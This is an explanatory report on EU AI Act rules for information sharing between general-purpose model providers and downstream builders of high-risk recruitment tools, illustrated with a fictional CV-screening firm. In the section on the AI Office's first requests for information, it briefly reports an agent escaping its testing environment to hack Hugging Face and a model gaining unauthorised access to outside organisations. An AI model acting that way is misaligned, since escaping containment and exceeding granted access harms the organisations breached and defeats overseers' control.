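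Companies can usually check a computation threshold before starting work, but it can miss small modifications that do a lot of damage. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, imagined a model that falsely accuses a law professor of a crime because its fine-tuning data contained news reports of similar accusations at the same organisation. They proposed combining the computation threshold with an assessment of whether the modification creates or increases risks. This would catch more of the changes that matter, but companies would find it harder to predict whether their modifications would count.

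The choice of test also affects companies further down the chain. Suppose the CV-screening firm fine-tunes Heron-2 lightly and licenses the result to a second recruitment company. Under the Commission's threshold, the firm is not a model provider, so Article 53 does not require it to tell the second company what data it added or changes it made. Heron AI must still document the original model, but it may know nothing about the fine-tuning.

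## Whether the information is enough to build a high-risk system, 2025 to 2026

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the maker of a recruitment tool must be able to show when it builds on another company's model, a problem very like the CV-screening firm's. The paper, by researchers from three universities in Pisa and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, concludes that the Code of Practice fails to address "significant information gaps" in the Act. That is partly right, but some of the gaps matter much more than others, and the CV-screening firm has more rights than the paper recognises.

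### 488 questions about a recruitment tool

The team first agreed on its terms and a scenario. In the scenario, an imaginary tool extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, turns it into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning), scores each candidate against the job and produces a shortlist for a human recruiter. The tool uses a bought-in model without fine-tuning. The researchers and the bank's developers and compliance staff then turned the legal requirements into questions over several rounds of discussion. Finally, they compared the evidence a firm would need with what the Act and the Code require model providers to share.

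The resulting toolkit has 94 checklist items and 488 questions on Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV, which lists the contents of a high-risk system's technical documentation. The table gives one shortened question for each article.

| Article | What the firm needs | A question from the toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life | What known risks to fundamental rights arise in normal use? |
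| 10 | Suitable and representative data, examined for bias | Is the test sample large enough to compare groups of applicants? |
| 11 and Annex IV | Technical documentation, ready before sale | What does the score measure, and how does the system compute it? |
| 12 | Automatic logs | Which patterns in the output would signal a risk? |
| 13 | Instructions for the employer | Do they cover the limitations of the test data? |
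| 14 | Human oversight | What helps a recruiter to interpret a score? |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Could a fault in a third party's system cause errors? |

The count of 488 questions somewhat overstates the legal burden, since a few questions appear twice and some concern measures that the toolkit itself marks as not binding. Nobody has yet evaluated the toolkit with users, and Punzi and colleagues leave that to future work. They identified the information gaps by comparing legal texts. They do not report asking a model provider for the missing answers, so the study cannot show how many a provider would refuse to give.

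### What the firm can test and what it has to be told

The firm can test for bias by changing the name on a CV, or the country where the candidate studied, and seeing whether the score moves. It can also compare results between groups of real applicants, but it would need about 3,500 CVs per group to tell a shortlisting rate of 30% from one of 27% with conventional statistical settings. Changing details on the same CVs usually takes far fewer.

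These tests matter more than anything Heron AI, the fictional supplier, could report about its model in general. As *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out, a model that appears fair in one use may have harmful effects in another, depending on the people affected and the system around it. Still, only Heron AI knows how it selected its training data, whether it checked the data for bias and which of its own tests the model failed. The firm can't test every combination of age, nationality, disability and occupation, so this information would help it decide which ones to test.

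The reasons behind a score are harder to determine. If the tool compares vectors, the firm knows the formula but not why the model placed a particular CV close to a particular job. If the tool prompts the model for a score, the firm doesn't know the formula either. The firm can remove one feature at a time and measure the effect. If, for example, scores rise by eight points on average when the firm deletes employment gaps, the model is probably penalising gaps, whatever explanation it gives. The toolkit warns that explanations generated by a model may be unreliable.

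Only Heron AI knows what behaviour it rewarded in training and why. But it probably couldn't fully explain an individual score either, and Punzi and colleagues acknowledge that even open models are opaque. Some of the missing information is therefore unknown to Heron AI too, so no disclosure rule can supply it. This still causes problems further down the chain, because Article 86 gives rejected applicants a right to an explanation from the employer.

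Silent updates are the clearest case for disclosure. The firm can score a fixed set of CVs every day and look for changes, repeating each run because a model's answers can vary even without an update. This catches a change only after it has happened, and only if it affects the kinds of CV in the set. Heron AI knows before an update what it will change and which test results got worse, but the Code does not require it to alert customers. Advance notice, with the old version available for a few weeks, would burden Heron AI much less than revealing its training methods, and would let the firm repeat its tests before the update affects real applicants. A firm that runs an open model on its own computers can avoid the problem by keeping the same model file.

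### Where the critics are right

Two of the study's statements about the legal texts are wrong. It calls Annex XII a "strict subset" of Annex XI, but Annex XII includes software versions and the model's interaction with outside hardware and software, which Annex XI lacks. This mistake hardly affects the argument, because the extra items are about connecting the model and have little to do with bias or scoring. The study also says the Model Documentation Form records "known limitations", but the Form has no such field, so this mistake makes the Form look more useful to the firm than it is.

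More importantly, the study's discussion of the Code leaves out the customer's right to request further information, which the provider must normally supply within 14 days. It also suggests that model providers that have not signed the Code have broad discretion over what to share, although Article 53(1)(b) binds them too.

*The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (Veale and Quintais, 2025) found "significant omissions and misstatements" in the Code, some of which could create a compliance risk for a company that relies on it. If so, a Signatory could follow the Code and still breach the Act. The Form's use of a range where Annex XII lists the "number of parameters" may be an example. The paper also identifies possible loopholes for non-commercial models, open-source models and fine-tuning along the chain. These loopholes affect who has to provide information, so improving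 the Form would not close them.

Ebers and Vargas Penagos argue in *Upstream, Downstream, and in Between* (2025), which Punzi and colleagues cite, that limits on disclosure to protect trade secrets may be proportionate but still leave the downstream provider with less technical information, and so less evidence that its system complies. The downstream provider's duties stay the same even when its supplier has a good reason to withhold information. Pölönen (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Yleiskäyttöisen tekoälymallin integroiminen suuririskiseen tekoälyjärjestelmään*, a student thesis from the University of Turku, and found the tension greatest over training data.

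### How far the existing rights go

The best reply to these critics is that the purpose test in Article 53(1)(b) can entitle the firm to more information than Annex XII lists. On this view, the short list matters less than whether the firm knows what to request and can challenge a refusal. The toolkit could help the firm work out what to request, because it links each question to a legal requirement.

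Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, argue that trade secrecy is a conditional limit on disclosure, and that a company refusing to share information should have to justify the refusal to an independent authority. They rely partly on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that trade secrecy does not automatically override a person's right of access under data protection law. The Court required an authority to weigh the interests case by case.

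It is uncertain how much this helps the firm. The case concerned an individual's fundamental right, whereas the firm wants information to sell a product. Margoni and King also read the duty to downstream providers as limited to what is strictly necessary for compliance. Their approach would make it hard for Heron AI to refuse every question about bias by calling its training data secret, but it would not necessarily get the firm the data.

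The other way to address the information gap is to test the finished system, which is a strong approach for bias. The toolkit applies Article 10 only to the firm's test data, because the firm does no training, and treats Annex IV's entry on training data as inapplicable. If that reading is right, the firm can meet its data duties without knowing exactly what data Heron-2 was trained on. It may still need some of that information to identify risks under Article 9.

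### Written agreements under Article 25

Article 25, which the Digital Omnibus amended in July 2026, gives the firm a separate way to get information. Paragraph 2 covers systems that become high-risk after their original sale. For example, if an employer starts ranking applicants with a general office chatbot, that change of purpose makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system, and the original vendor must cooperate. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this cooperation includes, where relevant, supplying technical documentation, disclosing "known limitations and failure modes" and giving targeted access for testing.

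The CV-screening firm cannot use paragraph 2 to get what it wants from Heron AI, because the paragraph binds the original provider of an AI system and Heron AI supplies only a model. An original provider is also exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

Paragraph 4 does cover the firm. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process for it must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs "to fully comply" with the Act. The newly added words "AI model" remove any doubt that Heron AI is covered. The firm could use the agreement to obtain notice of updates, bias test results and a named contact for incidents.

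Article 25(4) exempts open-source suppliers from the requirement for a written agreement, but not if they supply a general-purpose model. The developer of an open model may therefore owe an agreement even though it is exempt from Article 53(1)(b). It is hard to see how an agreement would work when a firm just downloads the model.

Article 25(5) protects trade secrets under paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4. This may be a drafting error, since paragraph 3 does not require anyone to share anything, and a recital says that suppliers under paragraph 4 should not have to compromise their trade secrets. A firm could still argue that the binding text gives Heron AI less room to refuse than Article 53 does. In practice, Heron AI would have to agree to the terms, and Article 25 has no rule for what happens if the two companies cannot agree.

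### How suppliers might share information

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) makes the most detailed proposals for putting Article 25(4) into practice. Schnurr is a professor at the University of Regensburg and wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include companies and regulators. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or gave input to the series the paper belongs to, but are not responsible for its contents. Microsoft has a stake in the issue because it sells access to other companies' models and builds products on them.

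Suppose the firm buys an assistant that runs on Heron-2 from a software company. Under a direct arrangement, the firm would make separate agreements with the software company and Heron AI. Under a chain-based arrangement, it would deal only with the software company, which would collect what was needed from Heron AI. Schnurr accepts that the wording of Article 25(4) points towards direct agreements but prefers the chain, because the firm may not know all the suppliers and they may not know about the firm.

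The chain is more practical, but information can get lost in it. The software company may not understand why the firm is asking about vocational qualifications, or may leave out an answer that makes its product look bad. Article 25(4) also largely leaves open what Heron AI owes the software company when the information is for someone else. Schnurr wants the AI Office to clarify this.

He also distinguishes information that suppliers "push" to customers from information that customers "pull" by asking. Heron AI has to push updates, because the firm cannot ask about a change it has not heard of. But the firm has to pull information specific to its product, because Heron AI doesn't know what the firm is building. The Code's right to request information is a reasonable pull mechanism, but its push mechanism is weak.

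How much suppliers should share also depends on how sensitive the information is. Schnurr suggests publishing general facts, exchanging test results under confidentiality agreements and sending the most sensitive material to an authority or a trusted third party. The last option would assure the firm that someone had checked Heron AI's data, but the firm would not receive the information itself. He acknowledges that Article 25(4) currently provides no stand-alone legal basis for this option.

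Schnurr would let suppliers decline requests that are not necessary for a specific duty under the Act, because he worries that broad or speculative questions would be costly to answer and would delay legitimate ones. He would allow wider requests where the supplier's product has more influence on the system's risks. That should favour the CV-screening firm, since Heron-2 does the scoring. His list of what suppliers may need to provide includes variations in performance, possible triggers of deterioration and the scope of testing, none of which has a field in the Form. He treats the Form as a starting point and accepts, perhaps unexpectedly given the paper's list of supporters, that high-risk systems may require more.

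### What it would cost to let suppliers opt out

Of Schnurr's proposals, the one most likely to hurt buyers would let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms of service. Article 25(4) contains no such exception, unlike Article 25(2). Schnurr would disregard the exclusion if the supplier both had a contract concerning the high-risk system and had shown, through its conduct or the circumstances, that it knew of and accepted the use, for example by marketing its model for recruitment. He argues that uncertain or excessive duties could otherwise lead suppliers to withhold their products altogether from high-risk fields, including socially valuable ones such as medicine.

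An exclusion, though, withholds the product from the firm, which would have to find another model, perhaps a worse or more expensive one, or break its contract and lose its claim to help under Article 25(4). If most leading providers excluded recruitment, the remaining ones could charge more and disclose less. The French presidency's 2022 draft had a similar exemption, which the final Act did not keep for model providers. The main benefit to the firm is that it would learn of a clear exclusion before it had built anything.

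Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the firm "concerning that system". Many small companies buy API access by accepting standard terms online, and Heron AI could argue that such a contract concerns its API, not any particular recruitment tool. Unless the AI Office rejected that argument, the duty might protect only customers big enough to negotiate, who need it least.

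### Agents built from several models

These rules are harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy by using tools such as search engines. If the firm replaced its tool with an agent that used one company's model to read CVs, another's to rank candidates and a third's to write summaries for the recruiter, it would need agreements with all three providers, or with an intermediary that deals with them. If the agent also looked up former employers online, the firm might need agreements with every website the agent consulted.

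The last of these is close to impossible, because the agent chooses a website while it is running and the website's owner may never learn that the site contributed to a hiring decision. Schnurr notes that such services are often free to use but typically lack an open-source licence, so the exemption in Article 25(4) would not normally cover them. His requirement of a direct contract would solve this problem, and is more persuasive here than for model providers.

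Good documentation for each model would not be enough either, because new behaviour can come from the way the models interact. The summary model might leave out a qualification that the ranking model relied on, leading the recruiter to reject a highly ranked candidate. Updates also increase the number of combinations to test. If each of the three models has an old and a new version, there are eight combinations, and the firm may have tested only one.

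*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies the duties on providers of models with systemic risk as the Act's most significant response to agents' performance problems. Those duties do little for a firm whose agent combines smaller models. CERRE (2025) pointed out that the Act does not require providers of models without systemic risk and the companies using them to share information about serious incidents. If another customer had found that the ranking model failed on CVs in Polish, the firm might not hear about it unless its contract required Heron AI or another supplier to pass on such reports.

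### Model contract terms

Small buyers would benefit most from standard terms because they have the least power to negotiate. Article 25(4) allows the AI Office to develop and recommend voluntary terms but does not require it to. Punzi and colleagues reported that none had appeared when they wrote. In June 2026 Schnurr was still calling for guidance from the AI Office on information sharing along the value chain.

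An EU community of public buyers produced unofficial model contract clauses for AI in 2023, with support from the Commission, and the Society for Computers and Law has published its own sample clauses. The CV-screening firm could borrow from both, and should probably start with advance notice of updates and access to test results. But Heron AI can refuse voluntary clauses, and a small customer that pays per request has little bargaining power.

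## What providers disclose and how the duties are enforced, August 2025 to December 2026

A customer with little bargaining power depends on the AI Office to enforce Article 53, and the office has had that power only since August 2026. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well model providers have complied, because most of the evidence comes from documents the providers publish, and the information they owe their customers can stay private.

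### When each rule applies

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Article 53 starts to apply to newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce it |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI built into regulated products |

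The Digital Omnibus set the last two dates when it postponed the high-risk rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The CV-screening firm has more time, but it still has to choose a model, test it and negotiate a contract well before December 2027.

Article 53(1)(b) entitles the firm to a good understanding of the model, even before integration, as well as to the information it needs to comply with its duties. Heron AI could still argue that the firm doesn't need information to comply with high-risk duties it doesn't have yet, but the argument would be weak. The postponement probably does more harm to written agreements under Article 25(4), which is one of the high-risk rules. The firm may not be able to insist on an agreement until those rules apply.

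Customers using older models are worse off. A firm that builds on a model released before August 2025 may get the required information only four months before its own duties begin. Updates might not help, because the Commission's guidelines count them as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider could therefore claim the 2027 deadline for a recent version of an old model.

### Who has signed the Code

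Most of the large Western developers have signed the code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 companies in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. None of the best-known Chinese developers is on the list.

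For the firm, the practical difference is that customers of Meta lack the Code's right to request further information.

### What model providers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an annual measure of how much developers disclose. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution, use and effects. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, and gathered the information themselves for six. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025.

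That fall overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators, adding some on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. In 2024 every company in the Index had submitted its own report, and companies that do so tend to score considerably higher. In 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Mistral, whose score dropped by 37 points.

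Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Customers may need that figure to apply the fine-tuning threshold.

Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. They disclosed more about tests, which the Model Documentation Form does not cover, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model trained on those questions may score better than it should.

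Signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly on the downstream part of the Index, where they published more about their usage policies, among other things. This is weak evidence that the Code works, because companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign, and publishing a usage policy reveals little confidential information. Rishi Bommasani helped draft the Transparency chapter and co-wrote the Index, so the two may reflect similar ideas about what companies should disclose.

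The difference between types of business was larger. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent, perhaps because their customers ask for documentation and sometimes get it. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Mistral, a Signatory, finished in the lowest group.

Outsiders can also check the public summaries of training content. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 summaries by August, when it published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, and the lab thought another 46 models needed one. New releases and further searching explain part of the increase. Still, the lab had found only one Chinese provider's summary in August, and by December its list included summaries from DeepSeek,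 Tencent and ByteDance.

The summaries are often vague. In August no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. In December the lab gave OpenAI C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, while Pleias, a small French developer, got A+ on both for its best summary. Meta's grades were C and D+, the same as most of Anthropic's, even though Anthropic signed the Code and Meta refused, so signing seems to have made little difference to these summaries.

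### What customers can get

Public disclosure is an imperfect measure of compliance with Article 53(1)(b), which doesn't require the model provider to publish anything. A provider with a low Index score might send its customers a complete Form under a confidentiality agreement, while one that publishes a lot might still refuse to answer the CV-screening firm's question about German vocational qualifications.

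OpenAI's customers can request model documentation through an online form, according to OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page. Downstream providers can send Google questions about the Model Documentation Form through its *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* page. Any similar pages from Anthropic and Mistral are harder to find.

Both arrangements require the customer to act first, which fits poorly with the proactive disclosure that the *Model Documentation Form* calls for. A request form may be acceptable if it only checks that the requester builds AI systems and the provider then sends the documents immediately.

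Neither company appears to publish a completed Form, so outsiders cannot tell whether the entries are specific enough to be useful. The best evidence would come from customers reporting what they asked for and what they received. OpenAI does publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks, with its major releases (*Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, 2026). For the CV-screening firm, a system card could well be more informative about limitations than the downstream column of the Form.

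A firm that rents an open model from a cloud company may have no right to the documentation described in Article 53(1)(b). IONOS, a German cloud host, tells customers that the model's developer bears the duties in Article 53. That is probably right, but the developer may be exempt because its model is open source, in which case neither company owes the firm the documentation.

### Open models and their ancestry

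*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) examines how users of Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and datasets, responded to the Act. The researchers searched about 4.2 million documentation pages, a million discussions and more than 70 million records of changes. They read all 3,332 matches and kept fewer than 1,600. Most of the false matches came from the search term "AIA", which is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.

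Most documentation pages that mention the Act claim compliance or state who is responsible for it, often the user, without explaining how anyone complies. Some claim the Act does not apply because the model is not general-purpose.

The small number of mentions is poor evidence that developers are breaking the law. A page can contain all the information Annex XII requires without naming the Act, and many open models are exempt from supplying that information. The study also excluded pages that were not in English, and its collection period ended only a month after enforcement began. An earlier study by Mamirov and colleagues, which Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite, examined the content of 100 model pages and found that they usually included technical details but largely lacked information on safety and interpretability.

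Even a well-documented model may depend on other models that the customer has never heard of. Those models may, for example, have written or filtered its training data, or rated its answers. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced 15 families of models back to the datasets, websites and other models that had influenced them. They recorded 2,778 dependencies by hand, and some sources were nine steps away from the finished model.

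Faults can spread through these links. According to Hong and colleagues, an early version of Claude 4 was accidentally trained on false material generated by Claude 3 and then produced the same falsehoods. They also found that developers do not always disclose their sources, so the real number of dependencies is probably higher.

The Form would reveal few of these links. Providers use it to name the models they have modified or fine-tuned, but if a model only generated training data, they would just tick "synthetic data". Suppose Heron AI used another company's model to write practice CVs, and that model undervalued foreign degrees. Heron-2 could pick up the same bias, and the CV-screening firm would learn from the Form only that synthetic data was used.

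### The first requests for information

The European Commission calls technical discussions with model providers the AI Office's "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. The office moved to formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

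More than 30 companies received requests, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Euronews reported her remarks, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarised that report.

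Euronews linked the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

It is unclear whether the office asked anyone about information for downstream providers. Mätzler thought the August requests showed the office expected companies to have drafted their documentation, which could include the downstream part. But the publicly named subjects are mainly security, copyright and the risks of the most advanced models. It makes sense to start there when AI agents are breaking into other organisations' systems. Still, the CV-screening firm can't assume the office will notice a vague answer in Heron AI's Form.

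In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. Uuk writes the newsletter for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules.

### How a customer can complain

The firm can also take a problem to the AI Office itself. Article 89(2) gives downstream providers the right to complain about a model provider, and the Commission published a channel for this on 31 July 2026. Under the text reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, a complaint must include:

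- The model provider's point of contact.
- The relevant facts and the provisions concerned.
- The reasons why the customer thinks the provider broke them.
- Any other information the customer considers relevant.

Complainants must also explain why they count as downstream providers, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They email a signed form in any official EU language, preferably with supporting documents.

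Suppose the firm asks Heron AI for the results of any bias tests, and Heron AI refuses because it considers them a trade secret. A complaint has to allege an infringement of the Act, so complaining that Heron AI broke its promise under the Code would not be enough. The firm would have to rely on Article 53(1)(b) and explain why it cannot understand the model's limitations without the results. Its case would be stronger if it had given the same explanation in its original request.

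Complaining is commercially risky because the firm must give its name and may still depend on Heron-2. The Commission promises confidentiality, but the accused company can get access to the file to defend itself, as the marketing news site PPC Land pointed out. The Commission keeps personal data in the file for ten years after closing it. A separate whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports, but only from people with a professional connection to the provider, such as its employees.

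An employer that only uses the CV-screening tool cannot complain through the downstream channel. Anyone can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but it excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55. The employer would have to persuade the firm that built the CV-screening tool to complain on the firm's own behalf.

No complaint from a downstream provider appears to have become public. The Commission handles complaints confidentially, so this is weak evidence of how many companies have filed one.

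The maximum fine for a model provider is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that would be €300 million. The Commission's power to require corrective measures is more useful to the firm than a fine, which would not give it the missing test results. The Commission could use this power to require Heron AI to supply information that Article 53 entitles the firm to receive. But the Commission has announced no deadline for dealing with complaints, so the firm may have to launch its product or choose another model before it gets an answer.
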